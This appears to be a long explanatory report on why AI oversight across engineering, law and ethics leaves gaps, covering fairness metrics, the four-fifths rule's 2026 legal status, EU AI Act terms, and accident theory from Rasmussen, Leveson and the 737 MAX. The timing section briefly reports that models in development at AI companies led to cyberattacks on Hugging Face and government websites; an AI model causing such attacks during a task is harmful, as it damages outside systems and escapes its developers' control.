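| Produces | Scores and reports | Rulings, orders, fines, compensation | Advice and principles; for research, approval or refusal |
| Can compel | Nothing, unless a manager or a law attaches consequences | Disclosure, changes, payment, withdrawal from sale | Changes to research studies; little in business |
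| Tends to leave out | Slow effects on users and institutions | Harm that breaks no rule or has no clear author | How the finished system behaves |

### Abstraction

Computer science students learn early to describe a system only by its inputs, its outputs and the relationship between them. This is called abstraction, and the information hiding that Yoo describes depends on it. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that abstraction misleads researchers who try to build fair software, because fairness is a property of the court or workplace that uses a tool, not of the tool itself. The paper describes five traps that researchers can fall into as a result.

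The Framing Trap is the failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. Suppose a bail tool recommends jail for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its makers guarantee that it treats the groups alike. Judges jail everyone the tool recommends jailing, but in one group they also jail 8 more of every 100 defendants, whom the tool would have released. The jailing rates are now 28 percent and 20 percent. The guarantee is still accurate for the software, but it doesn't cover the court's decisions.

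Programmers value reusable code, which leads to the Portability Trap, where a solution designed for one social setting misleads or does harm in another. The same kind of classifier can pick out good job applicants or dangerous defendants. The worst mistake for an individual applicant is a false negative, when the program fails to pick out a good candidate, while for a defendant it is a false positive, when the program marks a harmless person as dangerous. Software that evens out false negatives between groups would therefore help job applicants but not defendants whom the court wrongly jails.

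The Formalism Trap means replacing a concept such as fairness with a formula that can't capture its full meaning. Different formulas conflict, and fairness often depends on procedure. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but may lawfully fire the same person for another reason. A formula that uses only outcomes can't distinguish the two firings, because their outcome is identical.

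In the Ripple Effect Trap, designers overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven reasons for punishing an offender, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. A risk score puts a number on one of them, keeping a dangerous person off the streets. Judges who see that number in every file may slowly give that reason more weight than the others without deciding to.

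The last is the Solutionism Trap, the failure to recognise that the best answer may involve no technology. A designer who begins with a risk score can keep improving it without asking whether the court needs one. If defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, help with transport might prevent absences that a better score would only predict more accurately.

Selbst and colleagues argue from legal doctrine and studies of earlier technologies, and they don't measure how often engineers fall into each trap. They also had single-purpose tools in mind. General-purpose models probably make the Portability Trap harder to avoid, because developers test them before anyone knows most of their uses. Since a model of everything would lose the benefits of abstraction, Selbst and colleagues suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element, such as the score and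 the judge who reads it, and making clear what the guarantee covers.

### Legal remit

Officials may examine only what the law covers, so gaps remain until legislators amend it. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) reports that the AI Act leaves military and national security AI largely unregulated, and that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers AI harms on platforms but not standalone chatbots. The Digital Services Act might therefore cover a harmful chatbot conversation on a social network but not the same conversation in a separate app.

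Gondwe (2026) argues in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that most existing laws target a specific act, whereas many harms from AI develop gradually through dependency and repeated decisions. If every large employer in a town bought the same hiring program, an applicant it marked down would struggle to find work there, even though each rejection might be lawful.

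Data rules have a similar limit. They traditionally govern who may collect, hold and share a dataset, so they can miss information inferred from other data. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* describes a navigation app in Taiwan that displayed accurate countdowns for red lights, although the government kept the official timings on protected networks. The company had inferred the timings from GPS traces and the places where vehicles stopped, so restricting access to the official data made no difference.

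American officials often have to work with laws written for other purposes and industries. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares this practice to the shortcuts that pile up in badly maintained software. One of its examples is the export controls on Anthropic's models, which the government lifted within weeks after informal negotiations. Export law gives little guidance on how safe a model should be before people use it, which is presumably one reason the outcome depended on negotiation.

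### Standards of evidence

One profession may treat a finding as conclusive when another treats it as the start of an inquiry. Under a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a hiring test looks suspect if one group passes at less than 80 percent of the rate of the most successful group. If 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women pass, the ratio is 70 percent. An engineer might report a failure and stop there, but the legal inquiry continues, as Selbst and colleagues explain. The employer may show that the test is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The applicant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminated less. The ratio isn't enough to decide either point, though an engineer could help with the second by building the alternative.

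Regulators who rely on test scores also need to know what the tests measure, because a test's name can be misleading. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* describes how researchers measured stereotyping by associations between word pairs, some of them harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Two popular bias benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, began as tests of a narrow task, working out whom a pronoun refers to. Developers now commonly use them to assess "bias" in large models, but the benchmarks measure only the link between gender and occupation, so a good score doesn't show whether a model is biased about race, disability or dialect.

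Engineers may find legal evidence thin. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* contrasts an American measure that requires assessment by an independent third party with the EU regime, which relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity. In the EU, notified bodies examine only some high-risk products. A signed declaration is useful to a prosecutor because it identifies who is responsible if it proves false, but it doesn't show how the system performed.

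### Timing

Research ethics boards mostly review studies before they start, conformity assessment happens before a product is sold, and courts usually act only after a complaint. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes a series of accidents that happened between those points in the summer of 2026, when badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in development and testing, so checks timed for their public release would have come too late. The paper cites a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, but that figure doesn't show how serious most of them were.

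Other effects appear long after the checks end. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day might come to depend on it over a year, and only a study that follows users for that long could detect this. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, so the finding would apply to a product that is no longer available.

### Dependence on developers

Outside testers can examine only what developers give them access to. Testing is voluntary in Britain, and Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the AI Security Institute before release. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* calls this a first for a major model. It also reports that a parliamentary committee on human rights wants to give the institute a legal basis. That would help only if the law let the institute require developers to submit models, rather than just advise.

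Evaluators sometimes need information that access to the model doesn't give them. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), only developers can report with authority on where their training data came from, what their infrastructure costs, and how they treat the workers who label data and screen disturbing content. Developers sometimes lack information too. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that some computing providers won't give the zip code of their data centres, which makes a model's environmental impact hard to estimate.

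### What evaluations and rulebooks cover

In 2023, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation* found large gaps in the evaluation of generative AI. Evaluations concentrated on text, and no tool existed to check whether an audio model produced better speech in some dialects than in others, although researchers had already documented such differences in speech recognition.

Reuel and colleagues made a much fuller count in 2025, using 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from outsiders. They looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. They scored each subject from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand what the evaluators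 did.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside studies 2.64. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the two groups were selected differently. A developer's report was included because a model had been released, and it scored 0 on every subject it omitted. Outside studies were included because Reuel and colleagues had searched for work on these seven subjects, so an outsider who ignored a subject wouldn't have lowered the average. The scores also measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not the evaluation's quality.

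Developers and outsiders both covered sensitive content more consistently than any other subject, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports covered labellers and moderators, and outsiders hardly covered them either. Nobody can study these workers' conditions well without the developers' records, which developers have little reason to share.

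The average score for reporting on environmental cost fell from 2.25 for the 4 models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Developers used to publish this information, so difficulty alone can't explain the decline. One interviewee said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". There were only ten interviews, but these accounts are consistent with the drop in scores.

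Reuel and colleagues also report that developers are disclosing less about bias. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for early models but only vaguely for its latest. The quarterly averages show this decline less clearly, since the score recovered from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, higher than in any quarter of 2024. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) records a similar complaint from Udbhav Tiwari, an executive at the messaging service Signal, that model cards, the documents that describe a model's limits and risks, have become less informative.

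The count leaves out effects on society as a whole, such as inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model. It also excludes joint evaluations with bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which cover subjects such as biosecurity, so a developer with a low score may still have tested thoroughly for dangerous capabilities.

For legal rules, the closest equivalent comes from Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. In 2024 it compared eleven AI rulebooks and counted 744 requirements, more than half of which concerned either regulatory compliance and transparency or standards for design and testing. Consumer protection, data governance and content moderation appeared less often. A duty to keep a file and a ban each count as one requirement, and several of the rules have changed since. Still, officials who enforce requirements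 about documents and tests will mostly see what developers chose to measure and write down, so legal oversight can have the same omissions that Reuel and colleagues found.

### Regulators with engineers and testers who study society

People who oversee AI arguably work across disciplines more than United Nations University suggests when it claims that the conversations of lawyers, technologists and ethicists "seldom intersect". The British government has its own model testers, and academics who evaluate models publish detailed work on bias. According to TLT, the government's new risk toolkit for public bodies includes legal compliance, fairness, accountability and technical robustness in a single list of nine categories. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed how firms use and prepare for models with hacking abilities and concluded that governance and human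 oversight matter more than which model a firm chooses.

Mixed staffing reduces the problems of abstraction and evidence. An engineer at an employment regulator would know that a WinoBias score doesn't measure disability bias, and could try to build the less discriminatory test that an employer said was impossible. A social scientist on a test team might insist on watching judges use a risk score before anyone guarantees that the score is fair.

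Expertise does much less to solve problems of remit, timing and access. The AI Security Institute had plenty of staff who could test Claude Mythos 5.1, but it had no power to obtain the model. Hiring an engineer doesn't give a platform regulator authority over standalone chatbots. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that company evaluators who want to study moderators' working conditions must first persuade a manager that the results will help sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

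Governments may also hire technical specialists to address some AI harms but not others. In June 2026, Google proposed an industry-funded regulator for frontier AI that would pay competitive salaries to attract technical experts. As Gondwe explains, Google would leave common systems such as chatbots and automated decision tools mostly to existing law. The officials who deal with hiring software that discriminates might then have no more technical help than they do now.

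Even an institution with a broad remit and varied staff can examine some effects much more closely than others. The European Parliament's research service recently reviewed the European Commission's study of the likely effects of a proposed law on cloud computing and AI. According to Mondaq's recap, the service found that the study analysed economic effects in detail, covered social and environmental effects in less detail, and had gaps on fundamental rights and electricity grid capacity.

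## When engineers, lawyers and ethicists mean different things by the same word

Even a team of engineers, lawyers and ethicists has to translate between fields. If a law requires a system to be fair or accurate, someone has to write a test for that. *Barriers to Regulating AI* (Lee, Orr and colleagues) observes that this work often falls to engineers and data scientists, and that many of the codes they start from are imprecise. Their test can therefore be sound but measure something other than what the lawyers meant.

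### A hiring model and two groups of applicants

In a hypothetical example, a company uses a model to choose whom to hire, and 1,000 people apply from each of two racial groups. In group A, 500 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 200 are. We assume for now that everyone agrees on who is qualified.

The company's engineer checks the model's positive predictive value (PPV), also called precision, which is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. The engineer also checks the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of qualified applicants whom the model rejects. The PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in both groups. The engineer correctly reports that the model is equally precise and equally good at detecting qualified applicants in both groups.

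```
Each mark stands for 20 applicants.

           Selected                     Rejected
Group A    ####################xxxxx    ooooo....................
Group B    ########xx                   oo......................................

#  qualified, selected      x  unqualified, selected
o  qualified, rejected      .  unqualified, rejected
```

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants who are qualified | 50% | 20% |
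| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects. In group A, the model selects 400 of the 500 qualified applicants, or 80 percent. Those 400 make up 80 percent of everyone it selects, so it selects 500 people in all, including 100 who are unqualified. Group A has 500 unqualified applicants, so its FPR is 20 percent. In group B, the model selects 200 people, of whom 160 are qualified and 40 are unqualified. Group B has 800 unqualified applicants, so its FPR is 5 percent.

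Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the general relationship in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the prevalence, the share of a group that is qualified. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is the number of qualified applicants for each unqualified one. The second, (1 − PPV)/PPV, is the number of wrong selections for each correct one. The third, 1 − FNR, is the share of qualified applicants the model selects. The last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 in both groups, but the first is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model makes no wrong selections or no correct ones.

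Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica had criticised. In the Florida data that ProPublica published, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended within two years. Because these rates differed and COMPAS had roughly equal PPVs (the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend) for the two groups at the usual cut-offs, at least one error rate had to differ too. A high false positive rate hurts a group of defendants, but it benefits a group of job applicants, because more of its unqualified members get hired. People can therefore use the same equation to support opposite complaints, and Chouldechova warns that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

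### The four-fifths rule

A lawyer would probably start with the selection rates. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. Group B's selection rate is 20 percent and group A's is 50 percent, so the ratio is 0.4, half the rule's threshold of 0.8. Under the Guidelines this indicates "adverse impact", and the employer should then produce evidence that the model is a valid way to choose people for the job.

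A more accurate model wouldn't equalize the selection rates, because even one that selected every qualified applicant and nobody else would select 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B.

The ratio is only the start of the legal inquiry, and even there the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification* describes it as a rule of thumb, with exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio of the hiring rates is 67 percent, but the numbers are too small to mean much. Suppose instead that excluding people with arrest records would disqualify 10 percent of Hispanic people nationwide and 4 percent of non-Hispanic white people. The ratio of the shares still eligible is about 94 percent, yet the agencies would find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely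 to be disqualified.

Computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a definition of "disparate impact". *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) distinguishes four uses of the term. Lawyers can use it to mean a body of discrimination law, the chain of reasoning in a case, or a court's or regulator's finding that someone broke that law. Researchers on algorithmic fairness often use it to mean a formula. Under a definition from Feldman and colleagues, a dataset "has disparate impact" if one group's selection rate divided by the majority group's is 0.8 or less. Popular software toolkits now calculate this ratio.

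The formula leaves out the exceptions and the employer's chance to justify the test. It also changes the comparison group, because the Guidelines use the group with the highest selection rate, which may not be the majority. A ratio of exactly 80 percent passes under the Guidelines but fails under the formula. Watkins and Chen make a similar mistake when they introduce the rule as "equal to or less than four-fifths of the dominant group".

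Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths threshold to California guidance from 1972, citing an anecdotal account that some people involved in drafting it wanted 70 percent and others 90. Officials wanted a statistical test but knew that the staff who would enforce the guidance couldn't run one. Courts now give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and one federal court held that satisfying the four-fifths rule wasn't a sufficient defence. Watkins and Chen overstate slightly when they call the software metric "irrelevant" to a legal finding, since regulators used a similar calculation for decades to help decide which employers to investigate. But an engineer who programs a model to keep the ratio above 0.8 is using it as a target, not as a reason to investigate.

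### Who counts as qualified

An ethicist might question the label "qualified", which the engineer took for granted. Suppose the company had trained the model on managers' ratings of past employees, and the managers had underrated people from group B. As a result, 200 capable applicants in group B are labeled "unqualified", and the model rejects them all. The model then finds only 160 of the group's 400 capable applicants, which is 40 percent, not 80 percent. The engineer's report would not change, because it compares the model's choices with the faulty labels.

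American employment law has its own version of this question. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 requires a screening tool to measure what the job demands. Under the Guidelines, an employer can provide evidence of this by showing that scores statistically predict important parts of job performance, that the test contains a representative sample of the work, or that it measures a trait that matters for doing the job well.

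This is the closest the example comes to a shared method, since it gives the engineer a study to run and the lawyer a document to rely on. It still wouldn't satisfy the ethicist if the study used the same managers' ratings to define good performance. It also wouldn't settle whether an employer should train promising applicants who don't yet meet the requirements, perhaps because they went to worse schools.

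### The rule's legal standing in December 2026

The four-fifths rule remains in the EEOC's regulations, but the federal government has largely abandoned it. In April 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against disparate-impact enforcement, and the EEOC told staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations. According to Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact*, the agency now pursues a disparate-impact claim only alongside a claim of intentional discrimination. The EEOC also withdrew *Title VII and AI* (2023), its advice on AI hiring tools.

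The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then issued a legal opinion on 9 June, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines themselves are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. Title VII is the part of the 1964 act that covers employment. Under the opinion, selection tests are presumed to be job-related, and an employer need only show that a test rationally serves a valid business purpose. A ratio of 0.4 would no longer be enough to require a validity study.

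National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its rules in July and that the Labor Department's version ended on 26 October. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind parts of the Guidelines, probably including the four-fifths rule, with a planned effective date of January 2027. The EEOC's version matters most to private employers, and it was still in force in late November, when the law firm Jackson Lewis discussed the plan on its podcast *We Get Contracting* (2026).

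The company in the example could still be liable after rescission. Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion is neither a statute nor a court decision. Rejected applicants can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. New Jersey's rules on disparate impact specifically address automated hiring tools, and Illinois prohibits the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect. Vendors who audit hiring software may keep using the four-fifths rule, but clients should ask what legal question the vendor is using it to answer.

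### Explanation

When a bank's model refuses someone a loan, an engineer might explain the refusal by calculating how much each piece of information changed the score, and find that a recent change of address lowered it most. A lawyer wants to know whether the bank was entitled to refuse a loan for that reason, and whether the applicant can challenge it. The engineer's explanation could be accurate even if the decision was unlawful. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that law needs justification more than technical explanation.

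European law refers to explanation in several ways, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The GDPR mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in a recital, one of the introductory passages that guide interpretation. For some high-risk systems, the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system must give that explanation, although perhaps only the developer can say how the model works.

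Lawyers disagree among themselves about how much technical detail the GDPR requires in an explanation. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, an adviser to the EU's top court thought an explanation should cover both the general weight of each factor and the reasons for the particular result. An Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights. An engineer who asks the legal department what an explanation must include could therefore get either answer.

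The Supreme Court of India held in 2010 that public authorities must give reasons for their decisions, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes this duty to apply whatever tools an official uses. A chart of a model's most influential inputs wouldn't meet such a duty unless an official could defend those inputs as reasons.

### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. By this measure, the hiring model is 80 percent accurate for group A and 92 percent accurate for group B. The figure for group B is high mostly because the model correctly rejects so many people in that group. If it rejected everyone in group B, it would still be 80 percent accurate for that group.

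The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", using the word in a broader sense than the statistical one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) cites the European Commission's instructions to standards bodies, which define accuracy as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for and warn against confusing the two senses. The paper gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 percent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

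Developers therefore have to choose which measures to use, how to balance them, what data to test on and what score is good enough. Each choice affects who is harmed by errors. A cut-off that misses fewer melanomas will usually lead to more biopsies for healthy people, and no statistical method can determine how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis.

Compliance questions can easily avoid these choices. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into a checklist for hiring systems. One question is whether the design ensures an appropriate level of accuracy, which repeats the legal phrase and leaves the developer to interpret it. A more useful one is whether the employer using the system can understand the documented accuracy figures.

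"Robustness" also causes confusion. In machine learning, it covers both unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks, as *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) explains. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), the AI Act's robustness paragraph deals with errors, faults and inconsistencies, while attacks come under cybersecurity. A team that responds to a request for robustness evidence with attack test results may therefore provide nothing on ordinary faults. Not all legal writers follow the Act's division. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards.

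Some borrowed words are harmless. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) criticises the Act for requiring systems to "perform consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", on the grounds that this treats robustness as a kind of character. But engineers have long used both terms for pumps and aircraft without attributing character to these machines.

### Mistranslations and conflicts of value

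One way to tell a mistranslation from a conflict of values is to imagine that everyone has agreed on the definitions and the data, and ask whether they would still disagree. The confusion over robustness would probably disappear. Toolkit makers could rename their disparate impact metric "selection-rate ratio" without losing anything. A lawyer who wanted reasons for a loan refusal could say so, and the engineer would know that a list of input weights wasn't enough.

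The hiring dispute would remain. To raise the ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 without changing group A's results, the company would have to select 400 people from group B. Only 200 people in that group are qualified under the original labels, so at least half of those selected would be unqualified. If the company instead cut selections from group A to 250, it would reject at least 250 qualified people from that group. Everyone could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about whether the company should make either change or leave the model alone.

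The law is divided over the same question. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but not equal outcomes, and that pressure to equalise results pushes employers to decide by race. It cites the city of New Haven, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outscored others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009 because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. An engineer who tries to avoid one legal problem by lowering group B's passing score to reach 0.8 could therefore create another.

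Congress can choose between these positions, within constitutional limits that the courts decide. Better definitions or a better model won't settle the question. Until Congress or the courts do, a company has to make the choice itself, and it should know that it is making one. If nobody raises the question, the person who sets the model's cut-off will decide by default, often without any authority to settle a question about race and employment.

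The EU has deliberately left many choices about accuracy to developers. Its product laws state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to standards. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards for the AI Act to describe procedures and avoid the hard questions of value, leaving developers to make those decisions and enforcement agencies to judge them later. Some of this delegation is sensible, since a legislature can't set an error rate for every medical device. But when an engineer asks a regulator to define "appropriate", the regulator may have no agreed definition to give.

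## How failures pass between oversight bodies

Investigators of accidents in shipping, aviation and heavy industry often find that a danger got past several competent people who were each checking something else. Many of the worst cases are systemic failures, in which harm arises from how several parts or institutions interact rather than from one part alone. The theory behind these investigations predates AI oversight, but it deals with the same arrangement, in which each specialist sees part of a hazard.

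### Rasmussen's levels of control

Over decades of studying industrial risk, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew on more and more fields. His group at Risø National Laboratory started with control systems for hazardous plants. They learned from accident records that they also needed psychology to understand the operators. Next they needed management research to understand the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually they brought in legal experts, because regulation affects how much managers care about safety.

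*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the control of a dangerous process as a stack of levels. Legislators pass laws, and regulators turn the laws into rules for particular kinds of workplace. Companies turn the rules into policies, managers turn the policies into plans, and staff carry out the plans. Each level adds local detail that people at the level above couldn't have known. Information should also travel back up, through logs, incident reports and safety reviews.

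Political scientists and lawyers study the top level, sociologists and management researchers the middle, psychologists the operators, and engineers the machinery. Rasmussen found that combining their separate models helped in designing tools for individual workers but didn't explain how the whole system behaved. People often adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it out. Technology also changes faster than management, and law changes more slowly than both, so a rule may be introduced after the machinery it was meant for has gone.

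One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions made at different times by people in different parts of the business. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and surplus passengers had made the ship less stable. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently, and had put the crew under time pressure. Each decision made sense to someone trying to run one part of the operation cheaply, but the people making these decisions couldn't see what other departments had decided.

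Rasmussen concluded from this and other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, that organisations drift towards the limits of safety because everyone in them is under the same pressure to cut costs in a competitive market. He argued that major accidents come from this drift rather than from a coincidence of independent failures. Market competition fits Chernobyl poorly, since it was a Soviet power station, and Rasmussen didn't compare the organisations that had disasters with similar ones that stayed safe. But his point that failures are not independent doesn't depend on a competitive market, because any pressure that all the checkers feel, such as a launch date, can weaken every check at once.

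Rasmussen also warns that people never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator can always find someone who broke one. Missed messages deserve the same caution, because an investigator who looks for memos that the right person never read will find some in any large organisation.

### Leveson on feedback and boundaries

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also treats safety as a problem of control. Accident reports traditionally trace a chain of events back to a root cause. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004), she argues that this method no longer suits modern technology. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same title, investigators choose where to stop tracing the chain, usually somewhere convenient. The method also works poorly for accidents in which every component worked as designed and their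 interaction caused the harm.

Leveson examines failures by asking why nobody enforced the limits that keep a system safe. She uses "controller" to mean anyone or anything that steers a process, such as a thermostat, a pilot or a regulator. A controller needs an accurate picture of the process and feedback to keep that picture current. Without feedback, it can give orders based on how the process used to work. For example, a regulator might approve an AI system in March and never hear that the developer replaced the underlying model in June.

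Problems are more likely where two controllers' responsibilities meet or overlap. Where they meet, each may leave a task to the other. Leveson cites the French psychologist Jacques Leplat's example of a steelworks where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to fix it.

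Where responsibilities overlap, two controllers can give conflicting orders that would each be safe alone. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after an air traffic controller told one crew to descend while the plane's warning system instructed them to climb. Company oversight of AI can fail through similar conflicts, or because each group assumes another has done a check. The hypothetical insurer's lawyers and testers had conflicting needs over the gender data. With a hiring model, an ethics board might assume that the lawyers have checked for discrimination, while the lawyers assume that the test team has.

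### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Each can truthfully say that their part was small, or that someone else approved it. This also makes prevention less likely, because people have little reason to look for gaps they don't expect to be blamed for.

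Accident theory can make the problem worse. Leveson wants engineers to look beyond blame to learn more from each accident, but an official who ignored a warning can also use "the system failed" as a convenient defence. Thompson argued that officials can still be personally responsible for what they contribute, even when many others are involved. An investigator therefore has to establish who knew what, and when, before calling a failure systemic.

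### An illustrative model of residual risk

Some arithmetic shows why gaps between remits can matter more than errors within them. The model is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a share g of all hazards lies in no function's remit. Three independent checks each examine all the other hazards, and miss shares m1, m2 and m3 of them. The share of hazards that gets past everyone is then:

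g + (1 − g) × m1 × m2 × m3

If g is 5 percent and each of the three checks has a miss rate of 10 percent, nobody looks at 500 out of 10,000 hazards. The first check misses 950 of the other 9,500, the second misses 95 of those, and the third misses about 10 of those. About 510 hazards, or 5.1 percent, get through, and nearly all of them are hazards that no one had the job of finding.

If one team then improves enough to miss only 1 percent, the total falls to about 501. Halving the gap instead, by adding 250 of the neglected hazards to the three remits, reduces the total to about 260.

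This result depends on the checks already being good. If each check missed half of what it examined, 16.9 percent of hazards would get through. Improving one check to a 10 percent miss rate would cut that share to 7.4 percent, while halving the gap would cut it only to 14.7 percent. An organisation with poor testers should probably hire better ones before changing who is responsible for what.

It is also a strong assumption that the three checks fail independently. Checks that all rely on the same developer's documents will tend to miss whatever the documents omit. Suppose each check still misses 10 percent of the hazards it examines, but half of these are hazards that none of the three can detect. The share getting through almost doubles, to 9.8 percent, even though each check's own miss rate is unchanged. Halving either the gap or the share of hazards that none of the checks can detect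 would then bring the figure down to about 7.4 percent.

| Assumptions | Hazards that get through |
|---|---|
| 5% lie in no remit; each check misses 10%, independently | 5.1% |
| As above, but one check misses only 1% | 5.0% |
| As in the first row, but only 2.5% lie in no remit | 2.6% |
| As in the first row, but the checks share half of their misses | 9.8% |
| As in the first row, but all three checks miss the same hazards | 14.5% |

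The last figure also applies if only one check covers each hazard. That may be closer to how AI oversight works, since engineers, lawyers and ethicists mostly look for different things. Nobody has measured g for AI oversight, and doing so would be hard because a hazard that no one looks for does not appear in anyone's records.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight control software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Investigators suspected it had acted on false readings from a single sensor. MCAS used no machine learning, but approving it required designers, certifiers and training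 specialists to share what they knew.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 and later asked a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review that work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) suggests that officials outside Boeing knew much less about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) than the system's designers did.

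Boeing designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns, then modified it to act at low speeds too. The review's chairman describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing didn't update all the certification documents to match, and nobody identified how much extra work the new version might create for pilots. The documents Boeing submitted also didn't evaluate MCAS as one complete function.

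The FAA had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, and the team was told of signs that some of these employees had faced undue pressure. Most aviation authorities delegate approvals this way, and the team didn't consider the practice unsafe in itself. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing may have had too few specialists, and it knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying the software were adequate.

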